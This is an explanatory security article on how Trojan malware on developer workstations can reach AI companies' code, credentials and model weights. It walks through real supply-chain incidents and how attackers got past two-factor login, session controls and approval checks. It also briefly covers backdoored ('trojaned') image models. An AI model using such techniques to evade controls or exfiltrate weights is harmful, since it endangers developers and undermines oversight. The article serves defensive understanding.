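# Trojan malware on developer workstations as a route into AI research networks

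## Trojans, developer workstations and AI research networks

A Trojan, or Trojan horse, is malicious software hidden inside a program, package or file that the user wants. When the user installs or opens that item, the malicious software also runs, with the user's permissions. Dan Edwards named this kind of attack, and James Anderson recorded the name in 1972.

Companies that develop AI are exposed to Trojan malware through their developer workstations, the laptops and desktops on which engineers and researchers write, test and submit code. Developers constantly install other people's software on these machines. The same machines have access to the AI research network, the connected systems on which the company stores its code and models and runs training and experiments. An attacker who gets a Trojan onto one workstation starts with that developer's access and may be able to use it to reach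 the company's trained models, its research methods, or the code that its computers will run next.

### What counts as a Trojan

A Trojan hides a harmful function inside software that the user wants. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *trojan horse* as a program that appears useful but also has a hidden, potentially malicious function that evades security mechanisms, sometimes by exploiting the legitimate authorisations of whoever runs it. Most of a Trojan's value to an attacker comes from using those authorisations, because the operating system treats it as a program started by an approved user rather than as a break-in.

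A Trojan may arrive in a fake product made for the purpose or in a real one that someone has tampered with. NIST's 2013 guide to malware on desktops and laptops allows for both, since a Trojan can replace an existing file with a malicious version or add a new one.

Trojans are easily confused with viruses, worms and backdoors. Viruses and worms are named for how they spread. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a virus as software that inserts a copy of itself into another program and cannot run until that program does, and a worm as a program that runs independently and sends complete working copies of itself to other computers. NIST uses "backdoor" to mean a malicious program that waits for an attacker's commands over the network and carries them out. Trojans often install backdoors, so accounts of a single incident regularly use both words, "Trojan" for how the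 attacker got in and "backdoor" for how the attacker kept access.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip or circuit. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) altered a radio board so that it leaked a model's weights inside ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, one byte per transmission. As with Trojan software, the victim wants the product and does not know about the malicious part, but the attacker must design or manufacture the hardware, or hire someone who does.

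In this field, Trojan malware is most easily confused with the "trojaned" AI model. NIST's *trojan* entry, which covers the machine-learning sense, describes a hard-to-detect modification that makes a model misbehave when an attacker supplies a signal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, describes image models that the programme's own testers trained this way. The testers added a coloured polygon to some pictures of objects such as traffic signs and changed the labels on those pictures, so that the finished model misclassified the object when the polygon was present. The harm comes from the model's outputs, not from a malicious program running on someone's laptop. According to Reese and colleagues, removing the trojan completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved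 problem. Below, "Trojan" always means the software kind.

### Four hard cases

Developers build most software from packages, units of reusable code that they download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. An attacker can copy a popular package, add a few lines that steal passwords, and publish the copy under a name one letter away from the original. A developer who mistypes the name gets the copy, which does everything the original does. The copy is a Trojan even though it works, because a second definition in the NIST glossary covers any "useful or seemingly useful program" with hidden malicious code that executes when the program runs. A working copy also suits the attacker better than a broken one, because the developer has no reason to look for a fault.

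If the package also uses what it steals to publish infected versions of other packages, the workable reading is that it is both a Trojan and a worm. "Trojan" describes how the software got onto the machine, and "worm" describes how it moves to the next one. The 2013 NIST guide calls Trojans "nonreplicating", which read strictly would exclude such a package. But the same guide says that many, perhaps most, pieces of malicious software combine several methods, and it advises organisations against spending much effort on sorting incidents into the classic categories. An older usage went further and treated a virus as simply a Trojan that copies itself.

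A model file can be a Trojan even though it is not a program in the everyday sense. Some formats for saving a trained model can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the instructions run when a researcher loads the file. A researcher who wants the model may therefore run an attacker's code by loading it, even if the model itself is sound. Conversely, a trojaned model saved in a format that holds only numbers will not ordinarily run the attacker's code on the workstation, however badly the model behaves in use.

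In the last case, an employee installs a remote-access program, which lets someone elsewhere control the computer, and knows exactly what it does. This case fails the test because the program's function is not hidden from the person installing it. NIST lists remote administration tools under backdoors, and that is the better label here, even though the attacker ends up with much the same control. The classification is less clear if a caller posing as technical support talked the employee into installing the program. It still does what its maker advertises, and the caller's lie is about who will be controlling the computer. One could argue that this is a Trojan under the 2013 wording, which refers to a hidden malicious "purpose", but not under the glossary's wording, which refers to a hidden function. The narrower reading seems preferable because defences that look for hidden code will find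 none.

### From laptop to cluster

AI companies arrange their research networks differently and do not publish the details. The main public reference on protecting trained models is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation RAND. In it, RAND accepts that the companies have information about their security that they cannot responsibly share. However, the main parts of these networks are common to most large software operations, and a single code change passes through nearly all of those parts.

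Suppose a researcher has an idea for adjusting how quickly a model learns over the course of training, which might make training cheaper. The researcher writes a few dozen lines of code on the **workstation** and tests the idea on a very small model. The test needs packages, which need other packages, called dependencies, that the installer fetches automatically. Many companies supply packages from a **package mirror**, an internal store of copies of public packages, so that each machine doesn't have to fetch them from the open internet. The workstation also holds the researcher's credentials, which are the passwords, keys, tokens and session cookies that prove identity to other systems.

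If the test looks good, the researcher submits the change to the **code repository**, the shared store of the company's official code and its full change history. A credential on the workstation identifies the researcher. A colleague reads the change and approves it.

The automated **build pipeline**, also called CI/CD, then collects the approved code, fetches its dependencies from the mirror, runs tests, and packs everything into a bundle that will run the same way on any of the company's machines. The pipeline has its own credentials, which may give it access to more systems than any one researcher has.

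The researcher then asks for time on the **training cluster**, a large group of machines with specialised processors that work together on one job. The cluster loads the bundle and starts training. At intervals the job saves the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to the **weight store**, where other systems later read them. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, service to the public, and installations run by other organisations.

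At many organisations, researchers log in to a cluster directly from their workstations and run experimental code that has not gone through review or a build pipeline, because research would be very slow otherwise. A trojan on such a workstation is one step from the cluster.

A Trojan in an outside package that the researcher picked up for the first test can run on the workstation, in the build pipeline and on the cluster, with different permissions in each place. The boundaries between those places have to let code through. A company may run a segmented network, in which traffic between the parts passes only through controlled points, but delivering new code to the cluster is a large part of what the network is for.

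### What an attacker may want

Model weights are the most obvious target. An attacker may also want algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The learning-rate trick in the example above would be one such insight if it worked. Credentials are a third target, though mostly as a means to something else. RAND groups their theft and misuse together as one of nine categories of attack on weights, alongside techniques for expanding limited illegitimate access.

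The fourth aim is the ability to alter code. An attacker who can change what the pipeline builds or what the cluster runs does not need to steal anything. They could disable a safeguard, or tamper with training data to produce a trojaned model of the kind Reese and colleagues studied.

Weights and insights are quite different targets. In 2024, RAND estimated that the weights of leading models took up terabytes and expected them to grow. It thought their size helped defenders, because copying so much data is easier to notice or block. Weights are also files in known places, which a company can keep on a limited number of guarded servers.

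An algorithmic insight may fit in a few sentences. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that insights exist in code on developers' hard drives, in documentation, in messages, and in the heads of everyone who needs them for work. They find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that even an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

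Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in how a thief can use them. Stolen weights work at once, and the thief pays to run the model but not to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to build a model with it, though a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. A capable recipient can use the insight again in every later model, and the savings can be large. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. How long any one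 insight stays valuable is hard to predict, since a rival may discover the same thing independently within weeks.

Model weights and the insights used to make them overlap somewhat as targets, because an attacker can learn part of how a company made a model from its weights. For a Trojan on a developer workstation, the most important difference is probably where each is stored. The insights are often already on the machine, but the weights usually are not, so an attacker who wants them still has to find a credential or code that gives access to the weight store, then move a very large amount of data out unnoticed.

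### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. To build the scale, it drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do anything an OC3 operation can.

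| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most OC2 efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
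| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most OC4 operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations |

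The wording in the last column is deliberately weaker towards the bottom, because even on paper SL5 supports only a plausible claim of security. OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs. They have little in common, but RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ.

The scale applies separately to each asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to insights and note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a claim that a company "meets SL3" is incomplete unless it names the asset. Both reports focus on theft and largely set aside attacks that alter a model or its code, so a high rating does not by itself show that a company could stop a saboteur.

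A Trojan does not require one of the more capable attackers in the table. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it obtains from others, as feasible at every level, including for an OC1 amateur with a few days and $1,000.

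## What a compromised developer workstation gives an attacker

An attacker who controls a developer workstation can usually do whatever that developer can do on the research network. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A developer workstation runs a great deal of code that its owner has not examined.
2. The workstation holds credentials for research systems, or can obtain them.
3. Research systems treat what comes from the workstation as the developer's own acts.

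If all three are true, one malicious item among the unexamined code is enough to give an attacker access to the research systems. It runs with the developer's permissions and uses the developer's credentials to send requests that those systems accept, so the attacker does not have to find a flaw in any of them.

A Trojan on a developer's workstation does not by itself give an attacker more than the developer's own permissions. If the developer cannot read the weight store, the Trojan alone does not expose the weights. However, many developers are allowed to create new credentials or change code that runs elsewhere, and an attacker can use those permissions to gain further access.

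Each premise also has a standard defence against it, and several incidents since 2022 give some idea of how well those defences hold up.

### Unexamined code and allowlisting

A developer who installs one package usually gets its dependencies too, and few people read them. Many developers also extend their code editor with add-ons written by strangers, and these may update automatically.

GitHub, which stores code for more than 150 million developers, had its own code copied in May 2026 through a poisoned version of Nx Console, a genuine extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Attackers put the poisoned version on the editor's official marketplace on 18 May, and it stayed there for 18 minutes, according to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). It worked like the real extension but also fetched and ran a hidden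 program that stole credentials. Developers whose editors updated automatically could receive it without doing anything.

GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) traced the breach to one employee's device, which the company isolated after detecting the compromise on the same day. By then the attackers had copied internal repositories. They claimed to have about 3,800, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own findings. GitHub found no evidence of harm to customer information held outside those repositories, though some of the repositories contained excerpts from customers' support conversations. It replaced its most important credentials within about a day, and later that month replaced the key it uses to sign updates to the self-hosted version of its software. GitHub promised a fuller report but does not seem to have published one.

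The poisoned extension itself came from an infected workstation. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached* (2026), the Nx team found that attackers had hacked one of its developers after an attack on TanStack, a set of widely used packages. The TanStack attack also affected OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral AI.

The best objection to the first premise is allowlisting, which permits only approved software to run. It blocks many Trojans, such as a fake meeting app or an unknown program that arrives by email, but is much less effective against malicious code that runs inside an approved program. Nx Console was a real product that a careful company might well have approved, and the poisoned version ran inside an ordinary editor. Packages often run inside an interpreter, a program such as Python that carries out instructions from text files, and AI researchers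 can hardly work without one. Developers also create new programs whenever they compile their own code, and no list can include those in advance.

A stricter company can approve each version of each package and extension separately. That would very probably have kept out the poisoned Nx Console, since hardly anyone would have approved a new version within 18 minutes. But reviewers would face a constant stream of updates, and in practice would mostly check where each one came from and how old it is. Strict allowlisting therefore helps by leaving developers running older code and less unexamined code, though most of what they run is still unexamined.

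### Hardware keys and short-lived tokens

A developer workstation can hold many credentials. In *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*, Infosecurity Magazine told anyone affected by the attack to replace every credential stored on disk, including tokens and the SSH keys developers use to log in to other computers. The attackers used credentials from a GitHub employee's device to copy internal repositories, according to security company Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*, which summarizes public statements and press reports.

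Hardware keys and short-lived tokens make stored credentials much less useful to a thief. A hardware key is a small device holding a secret that malware cannot copy off it, and the user typically touches it to log in. A short-lived token expires within hours or minutes. If a company uses both, an attacker who copies a developer's disk gets little of lasting value and cannot log in with a stolen password alone.

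Neither measure fully protects a session that is already open. CircleCI, which runs build pipelines for other companies, described such a case in its incident report (CircleCI, 2023). Malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. The report's list of malicious files includes an installer named PTX-Player, so the malware may well have been a Trojan posing as a media player, though CircleCI does not describe how it reached the laptop.

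The CircleCI engineer had already completed two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The malware stole the resulting session cookie, which a website issues after login so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. With the cookie, the attacker could impersonate the engineer from another location.

The engineer's job included generating access tokens for production systems, the live systems that serve customers, so the attacker could get into some of them. The attacker appears to have explored them on 19 December, and on 22 December copied data from them, including keys and tokens that customers had stored with CircleCI. The data was encrypted, but the attacker extracted the encryption keys from a running process.

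A hardware key would not have prevented this if the engineer had needed it only to log in, because the attacker stole the session cookie that the login produced. A shorter session might have helped more, since six days passed between the infection and the data theft, and a cookie that expired each evening would have forced the attacker to return to the laptop for a new one. But the malware could have stolen the new one too, and an attacker can work much faster. At GitHub, the poisoned extension's release, the theft and the isolation of the infected device all seem to have happened within about a day.

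The theft of the encryption keys also matters for model weights. A company can encrypt its weights in storage, but a machine that runs the model ordinarily needs them in readable form. An attacker with enough access to that machine may be able to take the readable weights or the key.

CircleCI's remedies included "step-up" authentication for employees who kept production access, which requires further proof of identity even during a valid session. It also set out to make its systems rely less on sessions and to make permissions expire sooner. A company can combine step-up checks with a hardware key that must be touched before each sensitive action, so that malware cannot complete the action while the developer is away.

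That combination is probably the strongest reply to the claim that a compromised workstation gives an attacker whatever credentials they need. But the attacker can still do anything that requires no fresh check, which for most researchers includes reading code. The attacker can also wait for the developer to begin a genuine action and substitute a different request. Most hardware keys have no screen, so the developer cannot see what they are approving with a touch.

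### Device checks, second approvals and the Bybit theft

A company can also make its research systems check the device along with the credential, so that they accept requests only from registered company computers that have, for example, up-to-date security software. This check could have stopped the attacker at CircleCI from using the stolen cookie on a different machine. It does not stop an attacker who sends requests through the infected workstation itself, because that workstation is registered and will pass as healthy until somebody notices the malware.

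Second-person approval requires a colleague to agree before an action takes effect. If the company enforces it everywhere that official code can change, an attacker with one developer's authority cannot alter that code alone. However, companies rarely require approval each time someone reads code, which is all the attackers at GitHub needed to do. Experimental runs on a cluster also often go ahead without approval.

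Approval also depends on what the approver sees. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though several employees had to approve each transfer from the affected wallet. Bybit managed those approvals through a web application made by another company, Safe.

The Bybit heist started at Safe, where attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens for Amazon's cloud service, which let them bypass multi-factor login. This account comes from a statement by Safe, based on an investigation with the security company Mandiant and quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Safe added that the developer was one of very few employees with higher access, which Rokhy's *Compromised Developer's Laptop at the Center of $1,400,000,000 Bybit Heist* (2025) also reported. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit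 Heist*, the attackers kept to the developer's working hours. This would have made their activity harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

On 19 February the attackers replaced part of the code behind Safe's web application with a version aimed at Bybit's wallet. They had designed it to activate at Bybit's next transaction, which came just under two days later, according to investigators' findings quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025). For everyone else the application worked normally. Bybit's approvers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, as NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft, had found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure.

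Safe called its findings preliminary. The attackers had deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, which left gaps in the reconstruction, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*.

The Bybit case applies only partly to code review. Bybit's approvers saw false information because the attackers controlled the software that displayed it. A colleague who reviews a researcher's code change usually reads it from the shared repository on a separate machine, so an attacker on the researcher's workstation cannot hide the malicious lines and can only hope that the reviewer misses their purpose. The Bybit attack would apply more directly to an engineer who maintains the review system itself, or the tool staff use to approve access to weights. Changes to that software therefore need a second person's approval too.

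The defences narrow the argument considerably but do not defeat it. At a company that has all of them, an attacker on one ordinary workstation may be unable to change official code or copy weights, but can probably still read much of what the developer reads and start experiments in the developer's name. That may be enough for an attacker who wants algorithmic insights.

### The OpenAI infections of May 2026

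OpenAI had some of these defences and was installing more when the TanStack attack reached it. A group called TeamPCP had compromised 84 versions of TanStack packages, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*. OpenAI published its own account, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, on 13 May 2026.

The attack affected two employees' devices in what OpenAI calls its corporate environment. OpenAI then observed unauthorised access, focused on credentials, to a "limited subset" of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could use. It did not say which repositories or how many. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material from the repositories and concluded that they had taken no other information or code.

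The company isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended user sessions, and replaced all credentials across the affected repositories. It temporarily restricted how staff could release code and hired an outside forensics firm. It reported no evidence that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or returned for further access. It also reported no evidence that they had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

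The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products. Developers sign their applications with a certificate's secret key, and operating systems check the signature before running them. Anyone with OpenAI's keys could try to pass off a Trojan as a genuine OpenAI app. OpenAI described the keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted" but did not say whether the attackers had copied them. It replaced the certificates as a precaution.

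Most users did not need to do anything, but OpenAI asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June, when it would fully revoke the old certificate. Immediate revocation could have blocked new downloads and first launches of legitimate apps. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on notarisation, Apple's separate check of Mac software before release. It arranged to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, so that macOS would by default block a fake app signed with it. It also reviewed past notarisations and found no unexpected signing.

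The two devices lacked settings that would have blocked the package. After an earlier incident involving Axios, another popular package, OpenAI had sped up work on several protections, including a setting that refuses very new package versions and software that checks a package's provenance (the record of who built it and how). OpenAI was introducing these protections in phases, and the new configuration had not reached the two machines. A company that has already chosen the right defence can therefore still be exposed through the workstations that receive it last.

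The account supports all three premises fairly directly. A common package brought in the malware, which could then reach what the two employees could access. The repositories they could read included certificates for signing software as OpenAI, which give an attacker much more power than read access suggests. The account does not establish that the attackers came near a training cluster or a weight store. OpenAI doesn't mention either, and the certificates suggest that at least some of the repositories concerned its consumer apps.

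The findings are OpenAI's own, although an outside firm was involved, and the company published them while certificates were still being replaced. Its finding of "no evidence" of misuse also depends on how much its logs recorded. Even so, the damage appears to have been small compared with GitHub's, perhaps partly because the malware searched for credentials rather than copying code in bulk.

### The public record on stolen model weights

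The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights from a leading AI company as of December 2025, although it noted other breaches at such companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed theft of weights seems to have become public between then and early December 2026.

News reports about "stolen" AI often concern distillation, which doesn't require access to a developer's workstation. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk and using them to train another model. It can copy some of the model's abilities, but it doesn't give the attacker the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused China-based companies of distillation in September 2026.

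People can also use a model without permission even if they don't take its weights. Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took weights or breached the core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on a risk report by Anthropic.

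Strong security alone does not explain the clean record. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. But Anthropic had conceded in August that its security was insufficient against state hackers and sophisticated insiders, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, so a company at that level cannot make a strong case that it could stop a state.

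The lack of confirmed cases could mean that capable attackers have not tried, have failed, or have succeeded unnoticed. How the CircleCI, Bybit and GitHub intrusions were discovered is relevant to the last possibility.

| Incident | What the attackers did with the developer's access | Time from infection to discovery | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircleCI | Copied customers' credentials | 13 days | A customer reported suspicious activity |
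| Safe and Bybit | Altered what Bybit's staff approved | 17 days | The money disappeared |
| GitHub | Copied internal code | Same day | GitHub detected the compromise |

Two of the three intrusions were discovered because they affected someone outside the infected company. An outside tip also alerted Anthropic to the contractors. Stolen weights might produce no such signal, since a thief could run the model privately while the original kept working. The company would then have to detect the copying, and the large size of the weights makes that easier only if the company monitors the route the data takes out.

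## How supply-chain attacks put Trojans on developer workstations

The supply-chain attacks that reached workstations at OpenAI and GitHub in May 2026 hid Trojans in software that developers had good reason to use. Attackers have got into developers' software by four main routes: putting a malicious package where an installer looks for a harmless one, taking over the account or release process of a maintainer (someone who looks after a package and publishes its new versions), earning a maintainer's rights through years of useful work, and breaking into the system on which a supplier builds its product. They have also tried to get in through the model files and coding assistants that AI researchers use.

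### Dependencies and install-time code

When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches that package's dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) calculated that installing an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

These lists usually give a range of versions, such as "1.11.21 or any later compatible version", so that fixes are installed automatically. The installer normally picks the newest version in the range, so installing from the same list can fetch different code from one day to the next.

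In June 2026 attackers used version ranges against Mastra, a popular framework for building AI applications. Microsoft (2026) found that they had copied a well-known date library and published the copy under a similar name, at first with no malicious code. About 18 hours later they published a second version that contained a Trojan, then released new versions of more than 100 Mastra packages that listed the copy as a dependency. Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* explains that the packages listed the clean version's number, so a reviewer who looked up exactly that version would have found nothing wrong. Because the dependency was specified as a range, the installer fetched the newer version, which contained the Trojan.

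A lockfile, which records the exact versions a project last used, prevents this until someone refreshes it. In *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, Corneci (2026) considered lockfiles the deciding factor in whether a machine was at risk.

Installing a package can also run code. Some packages need setup on the developer's machine before use, such as compiling a part written in another language or downloading a component that suits the processor. npm lets a package include a script for this and ordinarily runs it automatically. The script has the developer's permissions and is not restricted to preparing the package.

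The Mastra Trojan ran from such a script. According to Microsoft, any workstation or build pipeline that installed an affected version was potentially exposed, even if no one used the package in a program. Deleting the package did not help much, because the malware had already copied itself elsewhere and been set to start at every login.

Other malicious packages do nothing until a program loads, or "imports", them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security staff, gave the example of three versions of the Python package durabletask from 19 May 2026. Turning off installation scripts blocks attacks like Mastra but not ones like durabletask. This matters for AI research, which relies heavily on Python. Many Python packages arrive ready-built and run no script at installation, so a Trojan in one of them would typically run only when imported.

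### Package names and the wrong registry

Many organisations keep internal packages in a private registry and get the rest from a public one. If the installer checks both, an attacker can register the name of an internal package on the public registry, and the installer may download the attacker's copy instead. Security researcher Alex Birsan publicised this technique, called dependency confusion, in 2021 after using it to run test code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

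In December 2022, an attacker targeted PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building AI models. PyTorch publishes a test version every night for people who want the newest features. That version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. PyTorch had not claimed the name on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and the attacker registered it there. The standard Python installer gave PyPI's copy precedence. PyTorch warned that anyone who had used that installer to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December should remove it immediately.

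The fake torchtriton package collected and sent out details of the machine and files from the user's home folder, including SSH keys. It ran only when a program explicitly imported it, which PyTorch did not do by default, so not everyone who installed it lost data. The person responsible claimed to be a security researcher. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

The attacker needed only a free registry account and knowledge of an unclaimed package name, not a stolen password or access to PyTorch's systems. An amateur in RAND's lowest class of attacker could have done this. The attack was also well targeted, perhaps by accident, since people who install nightly versions of PyTorch are disproportionately AI researchers and engineers. A company can easily close this route by ensuring that its package mirror never fetches packages with internal names from the public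 registry.

### Stolen accounts and release pipelines

An attacker who takes over a real package reaches all of its existing users at once. Axios, which programs use to send web requests, is among the most widely used packages on npm. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the lead maintainer's postmortem of the March 2026 attack on Axios.

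About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted the maintainer. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and set up a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what the maintainer presumed were fake profiles of its staff. They then arranged a video meeting, where the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, thinking it was part of the meeting software. It was a Trojan that gave the attackers remote access, and the supply-chain attack on other developers' workstations began with it.

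The attackers used the maintainer's npm credentials to publish one malicious version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and another at around 01:00. Each brought in a malicious dependency that ran after installation, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026). Users noticed within the hour and filed reports on the project's public page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another member of the project raised the alarm and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

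Microsoft attributes both the Axios and Mastra attacks to a North Korean state group it calls Sapphire Sleet, whose main interest is finance and cryptocurrency. Accounts of how the group got into Mastra differ. Corneci wrote that it used the account of a former contributor whose publishing rights nobody had revoked. Mastra's incident report, as Penligent relays it, describes a current employee who received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account and clicked a suspicious link during a call. Mastra is better placed to know who its employees are, and the deception it describes closely resembles the one used in the Axios attack.

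Mastra had required its maintainers to use two-factor login, but its settings also accepted publishing tokens that skipped the second factor, and the attackers used one. The session cookie stolen from CircleCI similarly let attackers in without a second factor.

The attackers who hit TanStack on 11 May 2026 did not steal a maintainer's account at all. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how they used the project's own automation instead:

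1. That morning an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone may do with an open-source project.
2. An automated check, which measured how proposed changes affected the size of the software, ran the outsider's code before anyone had approved it.
3. The code left malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the check shared with TanStack's release pipeline. The attacker then withdrew the proposal.
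4. About eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change. The release pipeline started and loaded the files from the cache.
5. The malware took a short-lived publishing token from the pipeline's memory and used it to publish malicious versions.

The token's short life gave no protection because the malware was already running on the machine that created it. The new versions were also published under the identity of TanStack's real release pipeline, which limits what users can learn from checking a package's publisher. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a public copy of TanStack's security advisory, adds that the malware searched for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It infected the devices of two OpenAI employees, among others.

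TanStack acknowledged that it had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. It also thought it had been lucky, because the malware drew attention by breaking the project's tests. It wrote that a more careful attacker could have gone on publishing quietly for hours. Any AI company whose pipelines run unapproved code and share a cache with its release process has the same weakness, and the unapproved code could come from an infected workstation.

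### The patient newcomer and XZ Utils

An attacker can also become a maintainer. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody seems to have linked to real people, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share the job. Jia Tan gradually gained maintainer's rights and took over publishing releases.

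The XZ Utils releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the release download but not the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed them. On an affected system, anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands through the remote login service.

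Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils while measuring a database's performance. He noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He also remembered odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and posted his findings to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions and frequently updated editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

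This discovery depended heavily on luck. If the backdoor had been slightly faster, Freund might have had no reason to look. The malicious releases had been public for about five weeks, so a company that waits a few days before accepting new versions would still have accepted them. However, the attackers lost more than two years of work because one person investigated a delay.

Laptops rarely accept logins from the internet, so the XZ backdoor would have been little use against most developer workstations. The machines researchers log in to on a training cluster would have been more attractive targets, if they ran an affected version and the attacker could reach them. An equally patient attacker could put different malicious code into a package that researchers run on their own computers.

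### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds' network and planted a program on the system that built Orion. During the build, the program replaced a source file with a version containing a backdoor. The company's stored source code was not altered, and SolarWinds signed the finished product as genuine. It distributed the infected updates between March and June 2020.

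SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an infected update. In February 2021 the White House put the victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of its customers. By either count, the attackers hacked well under one per cent of those who received the Trojan. The operation ran for months before the security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in of its own.

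Orion usually runs on servers, so the SolarWinds attack is not strictly a case of infected developer workstations. But suppliers of editors and other desktop programs also have build systems, and a Trojan inserted into one would reach developers' machines with a valid signature.

The attackers who compromised Mastra were similarly selective. Their Trojan downloaded another program, which listed the software installed on each machine and sent them the list. On some machines, which Microsoft describes as high-value targets, they then installed a second backdoor and gained full control of the system. An AI company that finds a common package Trojan on a laptop should not assume that the attackers have no particular interest in it, because they may not have reviewed the information from that laptop yet.

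### Packages that spread themselves

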